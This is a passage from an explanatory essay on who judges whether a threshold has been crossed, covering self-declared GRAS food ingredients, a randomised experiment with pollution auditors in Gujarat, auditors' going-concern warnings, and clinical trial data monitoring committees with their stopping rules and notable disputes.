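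The proposal would close one gap, because a company that withdrew its notice would no longer satisfy the requirement. But for ingredients already on the market, companies could file a shorter form without explaining why the substance is safe. Consumer Reports' *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) criticises the lack of premarket safety evaluation, and *Self-GRAS No More*, from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, expects a significant legal challenge. The FDA is taking comments until December 9, 2026. Even if it adopts the rule unchanged, notification would become mandatory only about 20 months after the final rule is published.

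So the reform mainly addresses secrecy. The manufacturer would still make the first determination, but the FDA would have a chance to contradict it. The agency may struggle to do so. Its nominated head, Heidi Overton, said it needed more support to run a mandatory system (Zimmerman, 2026, *RFK Jr's food policy priorities need more resources to implement*).

### When self-judgment works

NHTSA labels most car recalls uninfluenced, and these presumably cover many defects that an outsider would have found later or not at all. But the count doesn't measure delay. GM's ignition recall would probably have qualified as uninfluenced, since NHTSA investigated its lateness only after GM had announced it.

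Food flavourings have a better record than one might expect from the worst GRAS cases. According to the FDA, a panel sponsored by the industry's trade association has evaluated 3,016 substances. The agency's regulations authorise 1,256 of these as flavours and prohibit 20. This is somewhat reassuring about the panel's judgment, but the FDA may have authorised many of the substances before the panel evaluated them, and its regulations neither authorise nor prohibit the other 1,740 as flavours.

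Self-judgment also saves time. Under the proposed rule, the FDA could take up to 405 days to review a GRAS notice: 45 to accept it, 180 to evaluate it, and two possible extensions of 90 days each. If companies had to wait for the answer, a safe ingredient could reach the market more than a year late, and the agency would spend much of its effort on notices that raise no questions.

The case for letting the bound party decide is strongest when others can discover a wrong decision and penalize it. Carmakers face owners who complain, a regulator that can overrule them and courts that can award damages. These checks were too slow at GM, but they eventually cost the company far more than the repair would have. A food company faces a weaker check if the FDA does not know that its ingredient exists. Similar problems of hidden evidence arise when governments forecast their own budgets, banks report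 their own capital or AI developers test their own models. In Egypt's case the evidence was public, but US law gave nobody outside the executive branch the job of declaring a coup.

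## What happens when the bound party chooses and pays the outside judge?

When evidence is hidden, lawmakers often require the bound party to let an outsider inspect it. Private auditors inspect company accounts, food factories and carbon offsets, and in nearly all these markets the company being inspected chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor can usually see more than NHTSA saw at General Motors or the FDA sees of ingredients that companies don't announce, but may lose the client by reporting that a threshold has been crossed. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with polluting factories in western India.

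### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sends the readings to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each pollutant has a legal limit, so an honest reading practically settles whether the factory has crossed it. The board acts on violations it knows of. In the year before the experiment, it had utilities cut off at least once at about 10% of the factories.

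Under the scheme's safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could inspect the same factory for at most three years in a row, and risked losing the certificate for a false report. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The board hardly used the reports because it trusted them so little.

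Working with the board, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a different system. The other 240 kept hiring auditors as before.

| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of them unannounced |
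| What the auditor gains by accuracy | Nothing | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the experiment, they also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the usual system, without telling the auditors beforehand. This gave the researchers two readings for the same chimney, one from the auditor the factory had hired and one from a college it had not hired. The two readings for particulates (soot and dust), which have a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, differed widely.

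| Particulate readings under the usual system | Auditors | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Over the limit | 7% | 59% |

The repeat checks did not show the auditors' cluster of readings just under the limit, as they would have if factories were cleaning their smoke just enough to pass. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges did, probably because writing down a narrow pass is cheaper than measuring and documenting how clean a factory is.

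Under the usual system, 44% of the repeat readings across all pollutants were over the limit, but the auditors reported only about 16% over it. They had therefore missed at least 29 of every 44 violations, a missed-alarm rate of at least 65%. Under the changed system, 38% of the repeat readings were over the limit and the auditors' figure was about 5 points lower, a missed-alarm rate of at least 14%. Duflo and colleagues describe this as a fall of about 80% in false reports of compliance. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the colleges placed only 14% there.

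The factories responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the changed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. But the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which is too small an increase to distinguish from chance.

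The way the board punished violations explains this odd combination. When its inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. When the reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. The dirtiest factories therefore had the most to fear from an honest auditor, and they were the ones that cleaned up. Factories slightly over the limit had little reason to change, even if the auditor reported their readings truthfully.

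### What deserves the credit

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show what random assignment, central payment or repeat checks would each have achieved alone.

Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. When this pay began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported in the changed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump in the other group. The researchers did not randomise this timing, so something else might have changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that auditors at factories under the usual system became more accurate after learning that the colleges had started checking there.

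In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported differently depending on who had hired it. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the changed system, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. Extra income cannot explain it either, because a firm with more money could have spent it on careful work for all its clients.

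Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the extra money or share it with the factory. If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable to them. Random assignment at the old price would not cover the cost of sampling. I think they are right, and this limits what we can conclude about independence from the experiment. The auditors in the changed group no longer depended on the factory, but their work was also checked, which is not true of most independent bodies.

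The changed system cost factories, auditors and the regulator more, by a rough estimate $1,300 per factory. The estimated benefit from lower pollution was $7,300, though estimates of cleanup costs are incomplete and the value of cleaner water is uncertain. The experiment also ran for only two years, and factories might have found ways to influence the colleges if it had run longer.

### How a company auditor decides whether to warn

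Auditors of company accounts are in a similar position, but their judgment is much less mechanical. A company normally prepares its accounts assuming it is a "going concern", meaning it will stay in business for the foreseeable future. The auditor must warn readers if that assumption is in serious doubt. The condition for a warning is "substantial doubt" about survival for up to a year after the date of the accounts under American auditing rules, and a "material uncertainty" over at least twelve months under international and British rules.

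The decision has three steps. The auditor first considers whether the audit turned up signs of trouble, such as repeated losses, shrinking cash or a loan the company may not be able to renew. If there are enough signs, the auditor asks the managers how they intend to survive and judges whether their plans, such as selling a factory or persuading the bank to wait, are likely to work in time. If serious doubt remains, the auditor adds a warning to the audit report. The accounts must also explain the problem, and an auditor who finds the explanation inadequate must formally criticise the accounts.

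Managers have the most influence at the second step, because they write the plans and the forecasts behind them. They also have a strong motive to argue. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange write in *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization* that negotiations over the warning become particularly contentious when managers believe that their plans make it unnecessary or that the warning itself will damage the company.

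Since 2002, American law has put some distance between managers and auditors by having a committee of independent directors, rather than executives, hire each listed company's auditor. The committee is still part of the company, however, and the company still pays the auditor.

### Failures without a warning and warnings without a failure

Researchers usually say an auditor has erred if a company fails without a warning or survives after receiving one. By this standard, American auditors do poorly on both counts. In a 2013 review of the research, Carson and colleagues reported that about half of the American companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their last audit report, and that 80% to 90% of the companies that did receive one survived the following year.

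Neither figure is a true error rate. Auditors are supposed to warn when there is serious doubt about a company's survival, and a company in that position can still survive. A sound company can also collapse within months because of a fraud or a lost lawsuit that no auditor could have foreseen. The survival figure is also weaker evidence of bad judgment than it seems, because a warning can be justified even when the company will probably survive. If a company has a 20% chance of failing, a neutral decider would also warn as long as a missed alarm does at least four times as much harm as a false one.

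So auditors seem willing to warn on modest odds, yet they miss half of the bankruptcies, perhaps partly because of which companies they warn. American auditors attached warnings to 19.6% of annual reports for the 2025 financial year, according to Ideagen's *Going concern opinions*, a summary of 20 years of filings. The rate was 36% among smaller companies and 0.3% among listed companies in the largest size class. More than 70% of the warnings repeated one from the year before, so most went to companies that had already survived a warning.

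Small companies run out of money far more often, which surely accounts for much of the gap. But an auditor also loses more in fees when a large client leaves, and the raw rates cannot separate the two explanations.

Changes in the rules show more clearly that auditors respond to the consequences they face for an error. Before 1989, American auditors had to consider a company's survival only if they came across evidence that put it in doubt. A new standard then made them evaluate it in every audit. Raghunandan and Rama (1995) found that warnings became more common afterwards, both for companies that later went bankrupt and for distressed companies that did not, so auditors missed fewer bankruptcies but gave more false alarms.

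In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to sue auditors. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) found that companies entering bankruptcy after that were less likely to have received a warning from their auditors, even among companies in similar financial condition. Warnings before bankruptcy became more frequent again after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, followed by its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The client chose and paid the auditor throughout these years, but the auditor's loss from staying silent changed, and the threshold for giving a warning moved as one would expect from the factory owner's example.

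### The British count

A British count looks worse than the American figures. *Reward for failure*, by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, examined the last audit report of each of the 250 largest publicly traded companies that entered liquidation between 2010 and 2022. Only about a quarter of these reports contained a warning or a formal criticism of the accounts.

| Companies in liquidation | Number | Warned | Share |
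|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in the count | 250 | About 63 | About 25% |
| Debts exceeded assets | 66 | 26 | 39% |
| Debts exceeded assets and the company reported a loss | 39 | 20 | 51% |

The last row is close to the American figure of one half, possibly because studies of American bankruptcies often include only companies that were already in visible trouble. Of the 250 British companies, 60% had reported no loss in their last accounts. Brackley and colleagues do not say whether they left out solvent companies whose owners had decided to close them. If they included them, the 25% overstates the auditors' failures.

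The 19 missing warnings in the last row are hard to excuse, though, because these companies had losses and more debts than assets in accounts that their auditors had just examined. Some may have had a parent company's promise of support or a credible rescue plan, but it is difficult to believe that all of them did.

The rates also differed by audit firm. Among the "Big Four" firms, which audit most large British companies, KPMG had warned 38% of its failed clients, Deloitte 36%, PwC 23% and EY 20%. Smaller firms had warned only 17%. Brackley and colleagues caution against reading this as a ranking, because KPMG and Deloitte had the weaker clients and would be expected to warn more. They still take the low figure for smaller firms as evidence that more competition would not by itself improve audits. If clients prefer lenient auditors, more choice could make audits worse.

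ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, replied that audits had improved since the building company Carillion collapsed in 2018, and that the count did not account for company directors' responsibility. It cited the regulator's inspections, which rated a growing share of audits as good. This is a fair point about recent years, since the count includes cases from before and after 2018. But Brackley and colleagues note that inspectors also reported improving audits before Carillion collapsed.

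### Consulting fees

Audit firms also sell their clients tax advice, consulting and other services, which gives them more to lose if a client leaves. Regulators have worried about this for decades. The European Union limits an auditor's income from such services to 70% of the client's average audit fee over the previous three years, and bans some of them. Accountants argue that consulting improves the audit by teaching them how the client's business works.

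If consulting fees make auditors lenient, auditors should issue fewer warnings about distressed clients when those fees are high. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no link in the United States between warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. They concluded that fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs the gain from pleasing a client.

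*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, which covers distressed American manufacturers, likewise reports no link between consulting fees and warnings, but it finds more warnings where audit fees were higher. This may be because a company close to failure takes longer to audit and the auditor charges for the time, rather than because higher fees make auditors more willing to issue warnings.

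In Australia, where the rules on consulting were looser, Geiger and colleagues studied 1,791 cases of companies that were financially stressed or had received a warning between 2004 and 2013. Auditors who earned higher consulting fees gave fewer warnings, as regulators had feared, but their decisions were also more accurate, as accountants had claimed, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed failures.

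The two results are compatible, as an invented example shows. Take two groups of 100 distressed companies, in each of which 10 will fail.

| | Low consulting fees | High consulting fees |
|---|---|---|
| Companies warned | 40 | 27 |
| Failing companies warned | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Failures without a warning | 4 | 3 |
| Survivors with a warning | 34 | 20 |

The auditors in the second group issue fewer warnings but catch more of the failures because they are better at distinguishing companies that will fail from those that will survive. A drop in warnings is therefore weak evidence of bias unless one also knows which companies stopped receiving them. Companies choose how much advice to buy, and those that can afford a lot may have prospects that are easier to judge, so the Australian result does not prove that consulting improves audits.

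The wider research slightly supports the regulators' view. Geiger and colleagues review twelve earlier studies from the United States, Britain and Germany. Eight found no significant link between consulting fees and warnings. The other four found fewer warnings or fewer critical opinions where fees were higher, and none found more. If fees made no difference, chance alone should produce a significant result in that direction in only about one study in forty. But some of the studies cover overlapping companies, and journals are more likely to publish positive findings. I think that high consulting fees probably reduce warnings in some settings, but that the effect is too small to appear reliably, and that the fees' effect on accuracy is unknown.

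These studies compare auditors who earn a lot from a client with auditors who earn less, but the client chose both, so the studies don't test what the Gujarat experiment tested. If dependence on the client's goodwill makes every auditor somewhat lenient, such comparisons will not detect that leniency, and a cap on consulting will not remove it. In Gujarat, auditors misreported on a large scale for a fee of about $500.

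Company audits may involve less outright fabrication than pollution audits, because a large audit firm has a valuable reputation to protect, investors can sue it, and a bankruptcy is more visible to the public than a factory's emissions. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history suggests this is not enough without regulatory oversight.

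### Changing the auditor

A company that dislikes its auditor's opinion can look for another auditor. Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, pointed out that comparing a company's opinions before and after a switch is the wrong way to test whether this works. The evidence had long suggested that it did not, because companies that switched after a bad opinion usually received another bad one.

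Suppose a struggling company's current auditor would warn it again with a probability of 80%, and a rival would do so with a probability of 60%. If many such companies switch to the rival, switching will spare one in five of them a second warning. It will still appear futile, because 60% of the companies that switch will be warned again. The effect of switching should therefore be judged against the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice.

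Lennox used the records of British listed companies to estimate what audit opinions they would have received if they had made the opposite choice about switching auditors. The estimates came from a statistical model of how auditors treated companies that switched and companies that stayed. According to the model, both groups would have received unfavourable opinions more often. This evidence is much weaker than an experiment because it depends on the model being right about opinions that no auditor wrote, but it suggests that companies know which auditor will be more lenient with them.

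An auditor who expects to be replaced may soften an opinion, so a company can influence an audit by threatening to switch auditors, even if it never does. AI developers hold a similar power over the outside evaluators they invite to test their models. Requiring companies to change auditors regularly does not remove this power. Gujarat barred factories from using the same auditor for more than three years in a row, but false reporting continued, presumably because the factory also chose the next auditor. Random assignment does remove the threat, but a new auditor needs time to learn a large company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this takes a lot of time.

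### Warnings that might cause the failure

Managers who argue against a warning often say that it will bring about the failure it describes. Suppliers may demand cash, customers may leave and the bank may call in its loan. This is a serious argument, and an auditor with no financial interest in the client could accept it. If a warning would destroy a company that could otherwise have survived, a false alarm does great harm and the auditor should wait for stronger evidence.

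The effect of a warning is hard to measure because auditors warn companies that are already in danger. Gerakos and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the harm a warning causes from the auditor's ability to foresee bankruptcy. They estimated that a warning raises an American company's probability of bankruptcy by less than one percentage point on average. If that estimate is right, managers usually greatly exaggerate the danger of a warning.

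The effect also distorts the error rates. A warning that causes a viable company to fail will look accurate afterwards. If the warning instead prompts managers to cut costs or lenders to renegotiate, and the company survives as a result, it will look like a mistake even though it had the desired effect.

The managers' argument is strongest for banks, since a bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to. KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts on February 24, 2023, and the authorities closed the bank 14 days later. KPMG also gave clean opinions to Signature Bank, which failed 11 days later, and First Republic, which failed about two months later.

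Silicon Valley Bank's accounts showed that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion in market value, nearly as much as the bank's entire equity of about $16 billion. The bank would have to take that loss only if large withdrawals forced it to sell the bonds. On March 9, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion. If the auditor had declared substantial doubt in February, that might have started the same run two weeks earlier.

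That doesn't settle whether KPMG should have warned. The test under the standard is whether there is substantial doubt, with no exception for companies that a warning would hurt. If the auditors saw the danger and kept quiet to avoid a run, their silence was forbearance, even if well meant. If they believed that the depositors would stay, they made a misjudgment that the banks' supervisors could also have made. The public record of the opinions doesn't show which happened, and an auditor the bank had not chosen would have faced the same dilemma.

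### Penalties and reform in Britain

If an auditor's losses from staying silent matter as much as the American record suggests, penalties could offset some of the client's influence, but British penalties have been small. Brackley and colleagues calculate that regulatory fines for poor audits between 2015 and 2022 averaged 0.85% of the Big Four's profits, while the average partner's pay rose by 31% between 2020 and 2022, to £872,500. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, imposed sanctions of £14.5 million in the year to March 2025, before discounts for settling, compared with £48.2 million the year before. Annual totals depend heavily on a few large cases, so the fall need not mean that the regulator has become more lenient. The FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2025* (2025) lists going concern and a lack of scepticism among the recurring themes in its concluded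 investigations.

In January 2026 the British government abandoned the audit legislation it had promised since Carillion's collapse, saying it would cost companies too much. Investor and business groups told the business secretary that this made further collapses without adequate warning more likely, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026). ICAEW and the researchers behind the British count disagree about how good audits are, but both had asked for the stronger regulator the legislation was meant to create.

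Accountancy Today reports that a revised auditing standard strengthens how auditors assess and report on whether a company is a going concern, starting with accounts for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The first full-year audits under it will therefore reach investors in 2028. Companies will still choose and pay the auditors who apply it.

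## How do independent committees decide when a clinical trial must stop?

The sponsor of a drug trial usually chooses and pays the monitoring committee, just as a company chooses and pays its auditor. But a sponsor that has not seen the interim results does not know when bad news is coming, so it has little opportunity to argue with the committee beforehand, the way company managers do with their auditors. This arrangement took decades to develop, and some trials still depart from it.

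### Why sponsors and investigators gave up the interim results

In early randomised trials, the investigators or the funder usually monitored the results as they came in, with no accepted criteria for stopping. Trials quite often stopped as soon as the difference between the treatments became statistically significant (Ellenberg, 2012, *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*). In 1967, outside advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed a formal monitoring committee in what is now called the Greenberg report. According to the FDA, they accepted that someone had to watch the data to keep patients safe, but thought people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about it.

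A company has money at stake in a trial, and investigators may have spent years on the treatment. Even someone with neither interest faces a conflict. *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees* (Ashby and Machin, 1993) describes it in cancer trials that recruit over several years. If one treatment seems to be doing worse, the next patients to join the trial would rather not receive it, but future patients need a reasonably definitive answer.

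Knowing the interim results can also distort a trial run by honest people. The FDA's *On the Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2001) notes that an investigator who has seen an early trend might recruit different patients or monitor the existing ones differently. Trials therefore use blinding, which hides from the people involved which treatment each patient receives, or at least how the groups compare.

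Blinding also leaves the sponsor free to change the trial. Ellenberg imagines a trial of a heart failure drug whose sponsor learns that a related drug has prolonged patients' lives in another study. The sponsor may now want to make survival the main outcome. If its statistician already knows that survival looks good in the interim data, nobody can be sure whether the outside study or the interim data prompted the change.

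### One review from start to finish

Before the first patient joins, the sponsor and the committee should agree on a charter setting out when the committee will meet, what it will see and which statistical boundaries it will use. For each review, an independent statistician with no part in running the trial writes an open report, with pooled figures on matters such as recruitment and dropouts, and a closed report that compares the treatment groups.

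Fleming, DeMets and colleagues (2017) say in *Data monitoring committees* that the reports committees receive range from a dozen tables to thousands of pages. They want the statistician to have all the trial's data and a budget for extra analyses, because a committee that had to ask the sponsor for another table might reveal its concerns.

The committee discusses the closed report with no one else present except the statistician. Fleming and colleagues prefer to start the meeting this way because it lets members control the agenda and decide what to ask the sponsor in the open session. They consider it potentially dangerous for the reports to label the groups only "A" and "B", because members need to know which group is taking the drug to weigh its risks against its benefits. Some people favor these labels to keep members objective.

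They also advise committees to reach a consensus instead of voting. Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue, and the report to the sponsor may consist of one sentence. The committee can also recommend a lower dose, a pause in recruitment, a new warning to patients or an end to the trial. It should then give the sponsor only the data needed to make a decision.

The sponsor decides whether to follow the committee's advice. If the two cannot resolve a disagreement, CTTI recommends that the sponsor send its decision and reasons, along with the committee's written advice, to regulators and ethics boards, which can take action themselves. The FDA's draft guidance similarly asks sponsors to report all recommendations that concern a product's safety, including those they reject.

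### The mathematics of looking more than once

Each time a committee checks the data, it risks mistaking chance for a real effect. Statisticians express the difference between two groups as a *z* value, which is the observed difference divided by the standard deviation expected from chance alone. If a drug has no effect, a single check has a 5% chance of producing a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96, and the probability of at least one such false positive rises with every additional check.

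| Number of equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level | Probability of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Five separate trials would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one false positive. Five looks at one trial have a lower chance because each look reuses the earlier data, but it is still nearly three times the intended 5%.

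In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed demanding very strong evidence at the start of a trial and less later on. For a trial with four equally spaced looks, their boundary at look *k* is

*z* = 2.024 × √(4/*k*)

which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Suppose a trial assigns equal numbers of patients to a new drug or a placebo, and the committee looks after every 100 deaths, up to 400. If the drug has no effect, each death is equally likely to occur in either group. The gap between the groups then behaves like heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses, and its standard deviation is the square root of the number of deaths. As long as only a small share of the patients die, this gives

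*z* = (placebo deaths − drug deaths) / √(total deaths)

| Look | Total deaths | Boundary (*z*) | Smallest gap that crosses it | Apparent reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.05 | 42 (71 against 29) | 59% |
| 2 | 200 | 2.86 | 42 (121 against 79) | 35% |
| 3 | 300 | 2.34 | 42 (171 against 129) | 25% |
| 4 | 400 | 2.02 | 42 (221 against 179) | 19% |

The square roots cancel out, so the rule requires the same gap of 42 deaths at every look. If the committee used 1.96 each time, a gap of 20 would be enough at the first look. A trial that looked only once, after all 400 deaths, would still need a gap of 40, so the extra looks raise the required gap by only two deaths.

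Suppose that at the second look 118 patients have died on the placebo and 82 on the drug. The gap is 36 and *z* is 36/√200, or about 2.5. This is below the boundary of 2.86, so the trial continues. At the third look the totals are 172 and 128. The gap is now 44 and *z* is 44/√300, again about 2.5. But the boundary has fallen to 2.34, so the result crosses it.

Waiting to stop a trial can harm patients. Between the two looks, 54 patients died on the placebo and 46 on the drug. If the drug works, some of those 54 might have lived had the committee recommended stopping at the second look. Trials use the boundary despite that risk to avoid declaring success for drugs that only looked effective by chance.

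### Why a boundary is only a guideline

A stopping boundary usually covers one outcome, but the committee has to judge the whole treatment. If a drug crosses the boundary for preventing heart attacks just as an unexpected liver problem appears, the committee may want more data before deciding whether the benefit outweighs the risk. Results from other trials may also affect its decision.

Ellenberg accepts this kind of discretion but objects to a committee ignoring a boundary merely because its members doubt that the effect is so large. If they wanted stronger evidence, they should have asked for a stricter boundary at the outset. This limit is sensible because a boundary does not work as a trigger if the committee can always ask for more evidence.

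Trial protocols give the committee different amounts of freedom. The *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, a trial in pregnant women, sets an O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 2.95 halfway through and leaves the final decision to the trial's steering group. *Multi-centre, randomised, open-label, blinded endpoint assessed, trial of corticosteroids plus intravenous immunoglobulin*, a trial in children with Kawasaki disease, sets a guideline that its committee should consider stopping for benefit only if the *p*-value is below 0.001, and requires a record of the reasons for disregarding the guideline. This record lets others judge later whether the committee used its discretion well.

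Committees usually need less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The FDA considers this appropriate, and it is consistent with how a neutral decider would reason, since continuing with a harmful drug injures people who volunteered for the trial, while stopping a safe but unproven one delays a possible treatment. The FDA allows exceptions, for example when a drug seems to work but may have a serious side effect and the committee needs to measure that harm more precisely.

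### How often do trials stop under a planned rule?

*An analysis of protocols and publications* (Stegert, Kasenda and colleagues, 2015) followed 894 randomised trials that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Only 257 protocols mentioned a monitoring board, and only 153 mentioned a stopping rule. Researchers ended 249 of the trials early, most often because they could not recruit enough patients. In 70 of these, the main reason was harm, early benefit or futility (little chance of showing a benefit).

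| Main reason for stopping | Trials | Protocol had planned an analysis or rule for that purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 24 | 6 |
| Early benefit | 9 | 5 |
| Futility | 37 | 4 |

The low figure for harm is not concerning, because nobody can write a rule for every unexpected side effect. But 37 of the 46 trials that stopped for benefit or futility (80%) had no matching plan, and most of these were futility cases. Stopping for futility without a plan makes it easier for a sponsor to drop a trial for commercial reasons and call it futile, although it does not create a false positive.

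Stegert and colleagues counted trials that stopped, so their figures do not measure adherence to stopping rules. A trial that crossed its boundary and carried on would not appear among them. Many of the trials also had no committee that could have broken a rule, and the approvals came before most regulators had issued guidance. Still, few of the early stops in the study resulted from a planned trigger, even in a field well known for such triggers.

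Trials that stop early for benefit also tend to exaggerate it. In the four-look example, a trial can stop for benefit at the first look only if the drug appears to cut deaths by at least 59%. If the true reduction is 20%, any trial that stops there will report at least about three times the real effect. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that had studied the same questions without stopping early for benefit. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the full-length trials found that a drug cut deaths by 10%, the stopped ones would typically have reported a cut of about 36%.

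This comparison probably makes early stopping look worse than it is. Trials that happen to produce large effects are the ones that stop early, so the results of stopped trials are biased upward and those of full-length trials downward. Ellenberg describes the counterargument that the bias is small, that statisticians can correct for it, and that denying patients a proven life-saving treatment to estimate its effect a little better would be ethically questionable. Both sides have a point, but the exaggeration matters most when a trial stops after few deaths. Bassler and colleagues found the largest discrepancies in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events.

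### Independence in practice

The limited evidence about how committees work comes mostly from their members. No one seems to have published a count of how often sponsors reject a committee's recommendation. Confidentiality agreements keep most disputes private, so the absence of well-known rejections does not prove that sponsors nearly always comply.

The appointment of members is a weak point. Hinga, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials*, interviewed 22 members from nine countries. Most had joined through colleagues or collaborators, often by simply accepting an invitation, and the process gave the impression of a closed club. Some said they joined because they respected the researchers or sponsors who asked them. Such members, even if honest, may find it hard to tell a colleague that a trial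 has failed.

Only one of the 22 had training specifically for this work. In an unpublished survey that Fleming and colleagues cite, 8% of members had training in how committees operate. Inexperienced members may depend more on the sponsor's account of what a committee normally does.

Government funders, which have no product to sell, have interfered too. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran the Women's Health Initiative, a large set of trials that included hormone therapy. Its representatives saw the interim data and would not let the committee discuss recommendations unless they were present. According to Ellenberg, the institute also sometimes pressured the committee about what to recommend. Many outside experts depend on government grants, which gave them a reason not to push their own views. The institute later changed its policy to allow sessions without its staff.

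At least 30 of the 257 boards in Stegert and colleagues' sample were to include a representative of the sponsor. Some reformers want a public body to choose the members instead of companies. Ellenberg doubts that one organisation could find suitable experts for every industry trial and suggests that the FDA could instead review the sponsor's proposed members and reject those with conflicts. The FDA would need more staff to do this.

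Patients may also sue committee members for failing to prevent an injury, and investors may sue them over a recommendation that hurts a company. Fleming and colleagues object to contracts that protect members only if they use the sponsor's lawyers, and to others that make members cover the sponsor's losses. A few of the experts they consulted worried that full protection would encourage reckless decisions. The greater danger is surely that a member who fears being sued will choose whichever recommendation is easiest to defend in court.

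### Three committees under strain

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is the best-known case of a possible missed alarm. In the VIGOR trial, about 8,000 arthritis patients took either rofecoxib or an older drug, naproxen. NPR's *Timeline: The Rise and Fall of Vioxx* (2007) reports that by November 1999 the monitoring board knew of 79 patients on rofecoxib who had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The coin-toss formula gives a *z* of about 3.5 for that gap. The board let the trial continue and asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart data. NPR also reports that the board's chair and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock.

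The board could argue for continuing because the trial had no placebo group, so naproxen might have been protecting the heart instead of rofecoxib harming it. Ellenberg notes that nobody can prove whether a financial tie influenced a particular member, but that the chair's shares surely added to the belief that the chair had not examined the safety data rigorously enough. Even if the board's judgment was honest, those shares made it impossible to defend convincingly. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004 because of its risks to the heart.

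In the LIGHT trial, a functioning committee could not stop the sponsor from publishing interim data. LIGHT tested whether a weight-loss drug combining naltrexone and bupropion was safe for the heart. In 2015 its maker, Orexigen, published results from the first quarter of the heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths that the trial planned to count. The results looked excellent, with 35 events on the drug and 59 on the placebo. Nissen and colleagues reported in 2016 that the totals had reached 90 and 102 by the halfway point, which means the drug group had more events than the placebo group in the second quarter (55 against 43).

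The early result had a *z* of about 2.5, the same as in the worked example, but a four-look O'Brien-Fleming rule would have required 4.05 to stop the trial at that first look. By halfway, *z* had dropped to about 0.9. After the disclosure, the trial's academic leaders recommended ending it, and Orexigen agreed. Fleming and colleagues say the breach spread misleading results and made it impossible to complete the trial. Patients and doctors never got the reliable answer that the full trial should have given them.

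AstraZeneca's dispute with its monitoring board in March 2021 was about how the company publicized its trial results. The company announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large trial conducted mostly in the United States. Within a day, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which supported the trial, made public the board's concern that the company might have used outdated data. AstraZeneca replied that the figure came from a planned interim analysis with a data cut-off in mid-February. Three days after the first announcement, it published an updated estimate of 76%.

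The correction was small, and the public quarrel may have damaged confidence in a useful vaccine more than the original figure would have. But the board had a good reason to object, since a company that chooses which interim figures to publish can mislead people without falsifying anything. Unusually, a government agency was willing to publicise the board's objection. Committee members in an ordinary company trial typically sign confidentiality agreements that last well beyond the trial. In 2017, Fleming and colleagues had asked what such members could do if a sponsor's public statements worried them, and mentioned mediation as a possibility.

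### The rules in late 2026

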